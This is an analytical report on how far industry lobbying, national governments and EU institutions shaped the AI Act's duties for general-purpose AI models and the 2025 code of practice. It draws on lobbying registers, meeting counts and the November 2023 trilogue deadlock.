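# How far industry lobbying shaped the EU's rules for general-purpose AI

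## How the rules were made and what they require

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It is a regulation, so it binds companies directly in every member state without national legislation. Most of the Act deals with particular uses of AI, such as software that sorts job applications, but Chapter V sets duties for companies that develop general-purpose AI models, the large models that products such as ChatGPT are built on. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how those companies can meet their duties. Developers, national governments, copyright holders and civil society groups all pressed for changes while the Act and the code were being drafted, and observers still disagree about whose efforts influenced the final texts.

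### What a general-purpose AI model is

For a long time, most machine learning models did one job. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) describes how developers labelled a set of examples, trained a model to predict the labels, and started again with new data and a new model whenever the task changed. Such models could be brittle. One that detected brain tumours well in scans from one medical centre did markedly worse on similar scans from another. In the 2010s, developers began to train a large model on one task and then adapt it to others instead of starting over each time.

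Developers train general-purpose models on enormous quantities of text, images or other data. They do this largely by self-supervision, in which the model learns to predict missing or upcoming pieces of the data, so people don't have to label it. The resulting model can translate, summarise, write code and answer questions, although nobody built it for any one of those tasks.

The legal definition, reproduced on the unofficial site artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page, follows this description fairly closely. A general-purpose AI model "displays significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and can become part of many different downstream systems. The definition applies however the developer releases the model, but it excludes models still in research or prototyping that nobody has yet placed on the market. The Act's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs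 before the articles) give large generative models as the typical example, and the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) quotes that passage to explain what these models are.

ChatGPT is a product, with an interface and features, built on a model that can also power other companies' software. Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops a model and places it on the EU market. A downstream company builds its own product on another company's model. The two often want opposite things from the law, because a duty that the provider avoids may fall on the downstream company, which has less information about the model and less power to change it.

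These models also did not fit easily into the law as the Commission first designed it. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels of risk, which the Act assigns to uses. The Act bans some practices outright, such as social scoring. High-risk uses, such as credit scoring or marking exams, are subject to heavy duties, and other uses to light ones or none. A model that can both mark exams and write song lyrics has no obvious level. Gstrein and colleagues also argue that something without a specific purpose is hard to place in a scheme that sorts by purpose.

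### Who makes EU law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes nearly all EU legislation and often supervises how it is applied. The European Parliament, whose members are directly elected, and the Council, made up of national government ministers, each work out their own position on a proposal. Both must agree on a single text before it can become law.

In practice they mostly reach that agreement in a trilogue, a series of closed negotiations between representatives of Parliament and Council, with the Commission also taking part. Each side brings its own version, and they bargain article by article. The formal votes come afterwards and rarely change much. A Council of the EU note, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), shows the routine: once Parliament had voted for its text, the Council could approve that position, and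 the act would pass in exactly that wording.

Under this procedure, anyone who wants to change a draft can approach the Commission officials who write the proposal, the members of Parliament who table amendments, or the national ministries that instruct negotiators in the Council. A company that fails in Parliament can try again with the French or German government. Parliament and the Council both published their positions on the AI Act, so outsiders can compare them line by line with the final law. But the trilogue negotiations in between have no public record, and much of what follows depends on what happened in them.

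### From proposal to enforcement

Gstrein and colleagues give most of the dates up to the Act's publication. Article 113, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the later dates when the Act's provisions apply.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act |
| 6 December 2022 | The Council settles its position |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament adopts its position |
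| 8 December 2023 | Negotiators reach a deal in the trilogue |
| 13 March 2024 | Parliament approves the text |
| 21 May 2024 | The Council approves the text |
| 12 July 2024 | The Act appears in the Official Journal |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the code of practice |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models begin |
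| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over those providers begin |

The 2021 proposal contained no rules for general-purpose AI models. The Council's position addressed general-purpose AI systems but left the Commission to decide later how some of the high-risk duties should apply to them. Ministers settled that position six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the text was essentially written before the release. By January 2023 ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users, and Gstrein and colleagues write that its popularity surprised EU legislators.

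Parliament was still working on its version and could react. On their reading, its June 2023 position was the first draft to take full account of these developments. It used "foundation model" for roughly what the adopted Act calls a general-purpose AI model, and a new Article 28b set duties for the companies that made these models.

The autumn trilogue nearly broke down over this question. Several governments resisted Parliament's approach, and in November France, Germany and Italy set out an alternative in a non-paper, an unofficial position document. The negotiators reached a compromise after a final session that lasted 36 hours, according to Gstrein and colleagues. It dropped the separate category of foundation models and kept one general-purpose category, with extra duties for the most capable models. It also relied on codes of practice, which had appeared in neither Parliament's position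 nor the Council's, so their origin has to be inferred from documents outside the negotiations.

Parliament then approved the text easily, by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. Providers had a year from the Act's entry into force to prepare. The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code meant to help them, but the Commission didn't publish the final version until 10 July, just over three weeks before the duties began.

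According to the European Commission, providers of the most advanced models had to comply with the rules from August 2025, a year before its enforcement powers began. It adds that most of the relevant providers have signed the code and are implementing it. *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, lists the powers the Commission gained in August 2026: it can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require a provider to reduce a risk, and impose fines.

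### What the adopted rules require

Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose AI model, whatever the model's size. The European Commission's *Article 53* page carries the current wording, and the duties come down to four. A provider must:

- keep technical documentation of the model, covering how it trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found, and hand it to the authorities on request
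- give downstream companies enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do, and to meet their own obligations under the Act
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect the wishes of rights holders who have opted out of text and data mining
- publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

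The AI Office is the Commission unit that supervises these models. Two annexes list the minimum contents of the documentation, and the information for downstream companies is subject to trade secret protection. Providers are exempt from the two documentation duties if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and make its weights (the numerical values that training produces) and some other information public, unless the model poses systemic risk. Article 54 also requires providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it, with the same exception for open-source models.

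The Act calls the dangers of the most capable models "systemic risk". It defines these as risks that are specific to "high-impact capabilities" and significantly affect the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risks must also be able to spread at scale through products built on the model. This definition is too broad to apply to a given model without a further test.

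Article 51 sets out when a general-purpose AI model is classified as posing systemic risk. A model belongs in this category if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Commission can assess with benchmarks and other technical tools. The law presumes that a model has them once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would pass this threshold in about twelve days if they ran at full speed throughout. Because the threshold measures computation rather than danger, the Act allows providers to contest the presumption. The Commission can also decide to place a model in the category if it has equivalent capabilities or impact, including after an alert from a panel of scientific experts.

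Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. In the notification, the provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk despite its capabilities, but the Commission may reject the argument. When the Commission has designated a model on its own initiative, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date.

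Article 55 then imposes four further duties. The provider must evaluate the model using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. It must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

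The whole list takes up a few lines of the law. The article does not specify how many tests are enough, who should run them, or how much risk a provider may leave in place. Words like "adequate" and "possible" are open to wide interpretation, which is why the code of practice became a second contest over the same requirements.

Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with the latest changes marked, includes Article 56, which governs the codes. The AI Office must encourage and facilitate the drafting of codes that cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55, including the level of detail in the training summary and the procedures for managing systemic risk. It may invite all providers to "participate" in the drafting, while civil society organisations, academics, downstream companies and other interested parties "may support the process".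 This could be read as giving the companies subject to the rules a larger role than the other groups. But the article also requires the AI Office to aim for codes that take account of everyone affected, and the wording alone doesn't show how much influence each group had.

Providers may rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until a formal European technical standard exists. Those that do not sign must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means. A provider whose model poses no systemic risk can sign only the part of the code that covers Article 53.

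Under Article 101, the maximum fine is 3 percent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. PYMNTS's *EU Publishes Final AI Code of Practice* wrongly gave 7 percent, which is the Act's ceiling for prohibited practices. The percentage sets the limit for companies with turnover above €500 million, so one with €100 billion a year could be fined up to €3 billion. The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, withholds documents, gives misleading information, refuses access for an evaluation or ignores a measure the Commission has requested. The provider has a right to be heard first, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. In setting the amount, the Commission must take into account any commitments the provider has made in a code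 of practice, which gives companies a modest financial reason to sign.

The Commission can amend the compute threshold and the annexes on documentation without a new law. It does so through delegated acts, secondary legislation that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within a set period. Lobbying over the rules for general-purpose models could therefore continue after the Act passed, and an account that ends in 2024 is incomplete.

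### What the 2026 amendment changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act for the first time, through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which relaxed or delayed several rules. The duties for high-risk uses, which had been due in August 2026, now start in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The amendment did not change the start dates for the duties of general-purpose model developers or for the Commission's power to fine them.

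The amendment changed only one paragraph of the articles outlined above, Article 56(6). The original version allowed the Commission to give a code "general validity" throughout the EU by approving it through an implementing act, a binding decision on how to apply a law. The amendment removed that power. It also made the Commission responsible for judging whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, a task previously given to the AI Office and a board of national representatives. The Commission must still take the board's opinion into account. This second change is smaller than it looks, because the Act already defines the AI Office as a function of the Commission. According to the recital in the version on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the approval power was removed because codes have limited legal effect anyway and do not need formal approval.

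The Commission's fallback power remains. If the AI Office finds a code inadequate, the Commission may still write common rules of its own.

A few changes elsewhere in the Act affect these companies. The AI Office became the sole supervisor of most AI systems that a provider, or another company in the same group, builds on the provider's own model. Companies can now also be fined for breaching certain duties to share information along the supply chain. For example, a company that supplies a model for use in a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on what information and technical access it will give. Separately, the European Commission adopted an implementing regulation in 2026 under the articles on model evaluations and fines. The wording of Articles 51 to 55 has not changed since 2024, so what developers asked for in 2023 can still be compared with the duties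 they ended up with.

### Access, attainment, influence and capture

People arguing about lobbying often conflate claims that need different evidence. For example, a critic may count a company's meetings with officials, find a clause that the company wanted, and conclude that the industry wrote the law. That argument has at least three steps, and any of them could be wrong.

Access is contact with the people who write the rules, such as a meeting, a phone call or an invitation to comment on a draft. It is the easiest of these things to count because the Commission publishes records of many such meetings, which is probably one reason it figures so heavily in the debate. But access gives a company only an opportunity to influence the rules. Officials may meet a company to hear an objection they then reject, or because they need technical information only the company has. The invitation in Article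 56 for providers to help draw up codes gives them access by law, but it does not determine whose wording the drafters accept.

Preference attainment is how close the final text comes to what an actor wanted, whatever the cause. Measuring it requires a record of what the actor asked for and the text of the law, and both exist for much of Chapter V. The results can still mislead, because companies may ask for more than they expect to get, and their public letters may differ from what they say in private. Industry also had no single preference. The duty to inform downstream companies requires work from a provider and helps its customers, so a clause that counts as a defeat for one company can count as a victory for another.

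Influence is the difference that an actor's efforts made to the text, compared with what legislators would have adopted without them. It is much harder to establish than attainment, because nobody can observe the law that would have passed without lobbying. A hypothetical case shows how much the two can differ. Article 52 gives providers two weeks to notify the Commission. Suppose a developer had asked for two weeks, but the negotiators had already settled on that period before they read its letter. The developer would have got everything it wanted without influencing the text. Now suppose it had wanted no duty to notify at all, the draft allowed three days, and its lobbying extended this to two weeks. It would have had real influence despite losing on its main demand.

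Regulatory capture means that rules or regulators serve the regulated industry instead of the public. Unlike the other three concepts, it requires a view of what was in the public interest. A company that gets a drafting error corrected has had influence, but the public may be better off as a result. Rules may also serve an industry without much lobbying, if officials already believe that whatever helps European AI companies helps Europe. Whether that counts as capture depends partly on the definition, and counting lobbying meetings would not detect it.

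There are three competing accounts of Chapter V. The first is that industry captured the process, with large technology companies using their money and access to replace binding duties with weaker ones and then helping to write the code that interprets the remaining duties. The second is that national governments decided the outcome, above all France, Germany and Italy, which had their own reasons to protect European developers and enough votes in the Council to make their objections count. The third is that developers lost the most important fights, because they ended up with binding duties, a special regime for their most capable models and the prospect of large fines, none of which they would have faced under the 2021 proposal.

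## The case that industry captured the process

Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels campaign group, makes the fullest case for capture in *Byte by byte*, published in November 2023 during the trilogue. The group argues that "Big Tech", its name for the largest American technology companies, had privileged access to senior officials that year and "largely succeeded" in keeping out the rules that foundation models needed. Its evidence comes from lobbying registers and documents released under freedom of information laws. The campaigners chose which documents to request and quote, but they published those from the Swedish government in full, so others can check their reading of them.

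### The sequence of events

The argument relies heavily on the order of events. By March 2023 the two members leading Parliament's work on the Act, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, had proposed to treat systems such as ChatGPT as high-risk. Members of Parliament registered 67 meetings on AI that month, the busiest of the year. Parliament then dropped that proposal for the lighter duties of Article 28b. Once Parliament had a position, lobbyists turned to the Commission, where meetings on AI peaked in June and July, and to national governments. In November, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for foundation models, and the December deal left out several duties that Parliament had wanted.

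Just before Parliament's final vote, Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) concluded that American companies and two European start-ups had "successfully captured the policy-making process". It said negotiators had deleted most of the binding obligations in Parliament's text, such as checks on fundamental rights, leaving only transparency rules and heavier duties for models above the compute threshold.

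The timing is consistent with industry capture, but also with other explanations. Companies lobby hardest when a proposal threatens them, so a burst of meetings in March 2023 would be expected whether or not they changed any votes. The proposal also had opponents inside Parliament. Axel Voss, a German conservative from Parliament's largest group, objected that it would class many harmless activities as high-risk.

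Campaigners have also declared victory for industry too early. In February 2023, Corporate Europe Observatory wrote in *The lobbying ghost in the machine* that the lobbying had "generated the desired results", because Parliament and Council had both put off the question of general-purpose AI. Four months later Parliament adopted Article 28b, its proposed rules for foundation models. In March 2024 Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) and two partner groups told the press that the Act "largely exempted" general-purpose AI from its rules. That is hard to reconcile with Articles 53 and 55, which impose binding duties backed by fines. A narrower claim is better supported, that the Act requires risk assessment and mitigation only for models with systemic risk. Parliament had wanted every provider of a foundation model to show how it dealt with foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights,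 the environment and democracy.

The charge of capture also rests on the view, held by Corporate Europe Observatory, that these companies' profit model is "in direct conflict with the public interest". The group wants officials to keep the companies at a distance, as health officials do with tobacco companies. The German group LobbyControl wrote in *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) that parts of EU decision-making were being "steadily captured by corporate interests".

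Not every watchdog goes that far. *Deep Pockets, Open Doors* (Kergueno, Aiossa and colleagues, 2021), from the Brussels office of the anti-corruption organisation Transparency International, says that lobbying can improve policy, since officials can't be experts on everything. It calls influence undue when it is opaque and disproportionate and leads to decisions that serve private interests instead of the public. Lobbying registers can help show whether influence was disproportionate, but not whose interests a decision served.

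### Who the officials met

Corporate Europe Observatory counted 277 lobby meetings on AI in Parliament's records for 2023. Of these, 185 were with industry and trade associations, and only about one in ten was with civil society. Parliament voted in June, and 225 of the meetings came before the vote. The data came from Parltrack, a project that collects parliamentary records, which had gathered it from Parliament's website on 12 October 2023. It included 12,924 lobby meetings from that year on all subjects. The researchers counted a meeting as one about AI if its title or a related field mentioned artificial intelligence in any language. They then sorted the lobbyists by type from public information, leaving the category blank where they found none.

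The imbalance was greater at the Commission. Of the 97 meetings senior officials held on AI in 2023, 84 were with industry and trade associations, twelve with civil society and one with academics or research institutes. Google met commissioners and their private offices ten times, almost as often as all civil society organisations combined.

Corporate Europe Observatory later gave a lower figure for industry's share at the Commission. Its *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act*, published in early December 2023, still gave 86 percent (84 out of 97, rounded down). Its March 2024 article gave 78 percent "in 2023", most likely because that figure covers the whole year. The 86 percent figure could not cover the whole year, because the group had published it in November, and Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* introduced the group's figures for Parliament with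 the words "so far this year".

For that explanation to hold, the group must have added at least eleven meetings to bring 84 out of 97 down to 78 percent, and eleven would be enough only if none of them was with business. If it added thirty, about half were with business. So either the officials met a much wider range of people late in the year, or the group changed how it sorted the meetings. The March article gives neither a count nor a method, so it is unclear which happened. The Corporate Europe Observatory press release from the same week describes the 78 percent as a share of officials instead of meetings, which is probably a slip.

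Business still had more than three-quarters of the meetings on either figure. Kergueno and colleagues provide a baseline for judging whether that was unusual. The researcher Jascha Bareis provides another in Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023), citing a count for the Digital Services Act, on the duties of online platforms, and the Digital Markets Act, on the market power of the largest ones.

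| Meetings counted | Period | Share with business |
|---|---|---|
| Senior Commission officials, all digital issues | December 2014 to 2019 | 84% |
| Senior Commission officials, all digital issues | 2019 to February 2020 | 75% |
| Commission, Digital Services Act and Digital Markets Act | Negotiation of the two laws | 71% (192 of 271) |
| Members of Parliament, AI | 2019 to 2022 | 56% |
| Members of Parliament, AI | 2023, to 12 October | 67% (185 of 277) |
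| Senior Commission officials, AI | 2023, to autumn | 87% (84 of 97) |
| Senior Commission officials, AI | 2023, probably the full year | 78% |

Business dominates the Commission's meetings on digital policy in every period, so its greater access on AI was fairly normal and can't alone explain how a particular law turned out. Industry also fought hard against the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act. Yet the Dutch research organisation SOMO, in *Innovation or irrelevance*, describes their adoption as a massive step forward for regulation in the public interest, despite some concessions to the companies. The AI Act and both of these laws might have been stricter if officials had met a wider range of people, but nobody can test that with these numbers, because there is no recent period of balanced access to compare them with.

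The counts also miss many meetings. The Commission data cover commissioners, their private offices and directors-general, but not the staff below them who draft much of the text. When Kergueno and colleagues looked at Parliament in 2020, only 48 percent of members had published any meetings. The counts can also be too high, because a keyword search for AI includes meetings about facial recognition or medical software that may have had nothing to do with foundation models.

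Lobbying of national governments is the largest gap in the evidence. The Council had no obligation to disclose lobbying at the time of Kergueno and colleagues' study. Yet Corporate Europe Observatory wrote in March 2024 that the start-ups Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha "tipped the scales" through the French and German governments, and that lobbying by Google and Microsoft had waned towards the end of the negotiations. If that is right, the most influential meetings were not among those the group counted most carefully.

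### Lobbying budgets

Spending has risen quickly. Companies and trade associations in the digital sector declared €97 million a year for lobbying the EU in 2021 and €113 million in 2023, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobby power in Brussels continues to grow* (2023). By October 2025 the annual total had reached €151 million, according to Kroet's *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (2025). Part of the increase comes from new entrants, since the total covered 651 organisations in 2023 and, according to TechCentral.ie (2025), 733 in 2025. The average budget also grew by roughly a fifth, from about €174,000 to €206,000. Over the same two years the estimated number of full-time tech lobbyists in Brussels rose from 699 to 890, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*.

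LobbyControl's newest figures, taken from the EU's register on 11 May 2026, include only organisations that declare lobbying budgets of at least €1 million a year. The 23 from the tech sector declared €73 million in total, more than those in finance (€66.75 million) or energy (€52 million). Meta led with at least €10 million, followed by Amazon with €9 million, Apple with €8 million and Microsoft with €7 million. The €73 million leaves out hundreds of smaller budgets, so it does not show that spending has halved since 2025.

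These budgets are self-declared in a voluntary register, and some are too high while others are too low. Campaigners worry mostly about companies that report too little, but when they complained about suspicious entries across all industries in 2025, about 95 percent of the almost €48 million in corrections came from reductions and deleted entries. LobbyControl itself removed 16 organisations from its 2026 list because their budgets looked implausibly high.

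Even an accurate budget would be little help in measuring lobbying on Chapter V, because the companies use the same money to lobby on privacy, competition, online advertising and everything else the EU regulates, and they don't declare how much goes to each. The €151 million and €73 million figures cover lobbying after the Act became law, so they are more relevant to the code of practice and the 2026 amendment than to the 2023 negotiations. Budgets do show who could afford to follow technical legislation for years and keep sending detailed proposals, and critics of the process put much weight on that capacity.

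### From meetings to wording

Campaigners say companies used their access to gain influence in several ways, including by having top executives press European leaders directly. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Google and the president of Microsoft travelled to meet European leaders, and Google's Sundar Pichai met three commissioners in one day. OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would leave the EU if it could not comply with the Act, though he later withdrew the threat. Bram Vranken, a researcher at Corporate Europe Observatory, told SOMO that the conversation then moved "from ethics to competitiveness".

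He may well be right about the change in mood. It is less clear that the visits caused it, because ChatGPT had just become famous and many European politicians were already afraid of falling behind the United States. Minutes of these talks are scarce. Campaigners obtained the record of a March 2023 meeting at which Microsoft asked the Commission to regulate the risks of applications instead of the technology. Outsiders can't request minutes from members of Parliament in the same way, but Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member, told Corporate Europe Observatory that in meetings with her, OpenAI demonstrated ChatGPT and asked for "flexibility", and Microsoft's ethics staff pressed for voluntary commitments.

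Google, Microsoft and Meta also proposed exact wording for changes to the law, including to Article 28b. Meta went furthest, sending national governments a 134-page table during the trilogue. Negotiators work from a document with four columns: the Commission's proposal, Parliament's position, the Council's position and the draft agreement. Meta copied the first three and replaced the last with "Meta's suggestion". It proposed changes to dozens of articles and sub-articles and gave a justification for each change. An overworked official could have pasted a sentence from Meta's column into a government's instructions. Few civil society groups have the staff to produce anything similar.

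The table is good evidence of what Meta wanted and of the resources it had, but it does not show that any government used the suggestions. *Byte by byte* appeared before the final deal, so the group could not have compared Meta's column with the adopted Act. Other demands in the released papers had mixed results. Microsoft wanted to remove references to independent experts from the duties on foundation models, and Article 55 does not say who must carry out a provider's tests. However, the US government had pressed for something similar, asking that the experts be only "sufficiently" independent, so Microsoft's lobbying is not the only possible explanation. Google and Microsoft also asked legislators to drop the disclosure of copyrighted training material, but Article 53 still requires a public summary of training content.

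Bareis writes that closed negotiations such as the trilogue favour well-connected lobbyists, because only they can find out what is being proposed in time to react. Citing Corporate Europe Observatory, he adds that three-quarters of the EU lobbyists working for Google and Meta had previously worked for a public body at EU or national level.

The group's main example is a paper of 13 October 2023 in which Microsoft asked that the Act focus "only on the most capable category of models". The press first reported on 17 October that negotiators were considering a special tier for such models, so the campaigners infer that Microsoft had inside knowledge. They may be right, but the released papers show that Google had already written in early September that the rules should focus only on the most capable foundation models, and then only in high-risk uses. The idea was circulating among companies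 more than a month before the supposed leak, and Microsoft could have asked for it without a tip-off. A few days after Microsoft's paper, Google urged negotiators to reject the tier. They later adopted it in a different form, so early information, if the companies had it, did not guarantee the result they wanted.

Secrecy makes the capture claim harder to prove or refute, because outsiders can't see which arguments the negotiators repeated, which they ignored, and which they had accepted before any company wrote to them.

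### Dependence on company expertise

Some critics think the decisive influence came before drafting began. In 2018 the Commission set up a High-Level Expert Group on AI to write ethical guidelines. SOMO reports that 37 of the group's 56 experts represented the tech industry and that nine of the academic and civil society members had funding ties to Big Tech. According to SOMO, this is why the Commission chose to regulate AI like a product, with technical standards written largely by industry, instead of starting from people's rights. But the EU had regulated machinery and toys in much the same way for decades, so the Commission could have chosen this model without the group's prompting.

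SOMO also describes a network of trade associations and think tanks that take money from tech companies and repeat their arguments. One of them, the Center for Data Innovation, claimed that the Act would cost the EU economy €31 billion over five years. Its parent organisation told SOMO that it would have reached the same conclusions without the funding, and called any suggestion otherwise "intellectually insulting nonsense". Both sides could be partly right, since a company can fund a think tank because the two already agree, and the money then helps a sincere opinion reach more people.

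*AI Policy for Whom?*, by Ericson, Carli and colleagues, argues that the problem is policymakers' assumptions, which place growth and innovation above justice and equity in the AI Act and elsewhere. This form of capture can occur without lobbying. It is also very difficult to test for, since a government may want growth because its voters want jobs.

Alvaro Oleart and Alejandro Flores Moleón (2026), in *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, tried to trace such assumptions in the texts themselves. "Technosolutionism" is the habit of treating social questions as technical problems that technology can fix. The two political scientists compared the expert group's guidelines of 2019, the AI Act of 2024 and the code of practice of 2025. They read each closely and coded passages under eight headings:

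- the future that the text presents as desirable
- geopolitics
- the values that justify acting
- the actors responsible for governing AI
- whether AI appears as a problem or a solution
- the policy areas linked to AI
- the kinds of risk
- the function that AI should perform.

They found the clearest contrast in who is responsible. The 2019 guidelines spread responsibility among developers, executives, regulators and citizens, and treat ethics as a subject of continuing public debate. The Act deals mostly with providers and deployers (those who put AI systems to use). The code gives most of the work to the companies that sign it, which write their own safety framework, define the level of systemic risk they consider acceptable, test their models against it and report to the AI Office.

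Oleart and Flores Moleón conclude that companies have become "co-stewards of regulation", helping to run the system meant to control them. Quoting the researchers Kausche and Weiss, they argue that this happens because companies know more than the regulator, present their preferences as neutral technical advice, and end up leading while legislators follow. They see the guidelines, the Act and the code as stages of one development, with the Act and the code "much more industry-oriented" than the guidelines. Campaigners similarly complain that companies had advantages in drafting the code, as Kroet (2025) reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*.

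Their comparison describes the finished texts well, but it includes no drafts, lobbying letters or interviews, so it cannot show who put the assumptions there. Some of the contrast comes from the type of document, because a law has to specify whom it binds, while ethical guidelines can address all of society. They find it telling that the Act never mentions Big Tech, but EU laws rarely name companies. They also write that the Act ignores the environmental costs of AI, although its annex on documentation requires providers to report a model's known or estimated energy consumption.

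Their findings also complicate SOMO's account. The document they consider most open to public debate, and most attentive to social and environmental harm, came from the expert group in which industry held two-thirds of the seats. Companies may have tolerated ambitious language there because the guidelines were not binding. Even so, the number of industry members in the group would have been a poor predictor of what it wrote.

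The point about risk levels is harder to answer. A company that defines how much systemic risk is acceptable, and then judges whether its own model stays below that level, has a power that a regulator would normally keep. The AI Office can challenge the company's judgement, and the Commission now has its enforcement powers. But officials need enough expertise of their own to recognise when a company has set the level too high if they are to use those powers well.

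## The case that national governments decided the outcome

In November 2023, national governments came closer to stopping the rules for general-purpose AI than any company did. Article 28b, Parliament's proposal for foundation models, could become law only if enough governments in the Council accepted it, and the EU's three largest countries refused to. People who think governments decided the outcome rely mostly on events in the few weeks before and after that refusal.

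### The November deadlock

At the trilogue session of 24 October, agreement seemed close. According to *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* (Kohn and van Neerven, 2023), Parliament gave up its plan for uniform rules and accepted tiers, with stricter duties for the most powerful models. Most companies in the upper tier would have been American. Spain, which held the Council's rotating presidency and negotiated for the governments, presented a draft along these lines on 5 November. The two sides still disagreed about who should define "most powerful". The Council wanted to leave that to the Commission, while Parliament wanted the criteria in the law.

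Four days later, France, Germany and Italy opposed any binding rules for foundation models in a Council working party, where national officials prepare the governments' common position. Spanish negotiators therefore had no clear mandate when they met Parliament's team on Friday 10 November, and Parliament's representatives walked out together, as Table.Media's *AI Act: negotiations in technical trilogue canceled* (2023) reported. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German conservative Axel Voss, was among those who left. He told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that he would have given the Act "maybe 0% or 10% chance" of passing that Friday, but by the following Wednesday he put it at 50-50.

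On 18 November, the three governments circulated a non-paper setting out their alternative. They argued that the risks of AI lie in its applications "rather than in the technology itself", so the Act should regulate uses and leave foundation models to "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023), a Reuters report in Inquirer Technology, quotes both phrases. Under their proposal, developers would publish model cards, short documents that describe what a model can do and where it fails. A governance body could help write guidelines and check the cards.

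"Mandatory self-regulation" sounds like a contradiction, especially because the proposal included no sanctions at first. The governments would consider penalties only after systematic breaches of the code, followed by a "proper" analysis of what had gone wrong and an impact assessment, according to a Euractiv report excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2023). An unnamed Parliament official told Euractiv that the paper was "a declaration of war".

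The threat was credible because of how the Council votes. A qualified majority needs 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. France, Germany and Italy have nearly half the population between them. They formally needed a fourth country to block a text, but Table.Media already judged in *AI Act: MPs reject waiver on regulation of foundation models* (2023) that statutory rules had no foreseeable majority.

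The Commission offered a compromise on 19 November. According to Kohn and van Neerven, it kept the tiers but softened the duties, dropped the term "foundation model", adopted the model cards, and added non-binding codes of practice without mentioning sanctions. The Commission can hardly have written it overnight in reply to the non-paper, but it had known of the three governments' objections for ten days. Parliament had also shown some willingness to compromise. On 15 November Brando Benifei, one of its two lead negotiators, suggested that leaving the details to a future EU body might end the deadlock, though he said this was "not the desired scenario", according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*.

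At the end of the month, France, Germany and Italy were still withholding support from a revised Spanish compromise, Agence Europe's *AI Act, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise* reported. Yet the final trilogue began on 6 December, and by early the next morning negotiators had agreed provisional terms for general-purpose AI. IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations* describes police use of AI as the issue that then held up the deal.

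It is not clear why the resistance gave way so quickly. Governments may have conceded on foundation models in return for some of the additional exceptions they badly wanted for facial recognition by police. Dragoș Tudorache, Parliament's other lead negotiator, had said in November that the disputes over foundation models, law enforcement and governance were "interlinked". A trade would fit the timing, but there is no public record of one.

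### What the three governments obtained

Their main demand, that the Act contain no binding duties for foundation models, failed. The Act has an entire chapter of them.

| Issue | Non-paper of November 2023 | Adopted Act |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for model developers | A code of conduct | Binding duties in the law, with a code to help show compliance |
| Object of regulation | Uses of AI only | Uses, and also the models themselves |
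| Information about models | Model cards based on developers' best practice | Documentation with minimum contents listed in annexes |
| Supervision | A body that could help write guidelines and check the cards | The AI Office, with powers to demand documents and evaluate models |
| Penalties | None at first, possible after systematic breaches | Fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

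The final rules partly reflect the non-paper. Codes gained a formal role, and the Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose AI until a year after their duties began, a weaker version of the non-paper's proposal to have no sanctions at first. The delay could equally have come from the usual practice of phasing in a new law.

Estimates of the governments' influence also depend on which earlier text the final Act is compared with. The Act is much lighter than the Article 28b that Parliament adopted in June, and Corporate Europe Observatory attributes the difference largely to the French-German-Italian front. But Parliament had already accepted tiers on 24 October, more than two weeks before the three governments revolted. Spain's draft of 5 November had the same basic structure as the adopted Act, with documentation and copyright duties for every provider and systemic risk assessments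 for the most powerful models. It also included audits and registration in a public database for models in the upper tier, and the Act has no equivalent audit duty. So the revolt can explain some of the softening between November and December, but not the move to tiers. Governments may have influenced that move too, since Spain was negotiating on their behalf, but earlier and less visibly.

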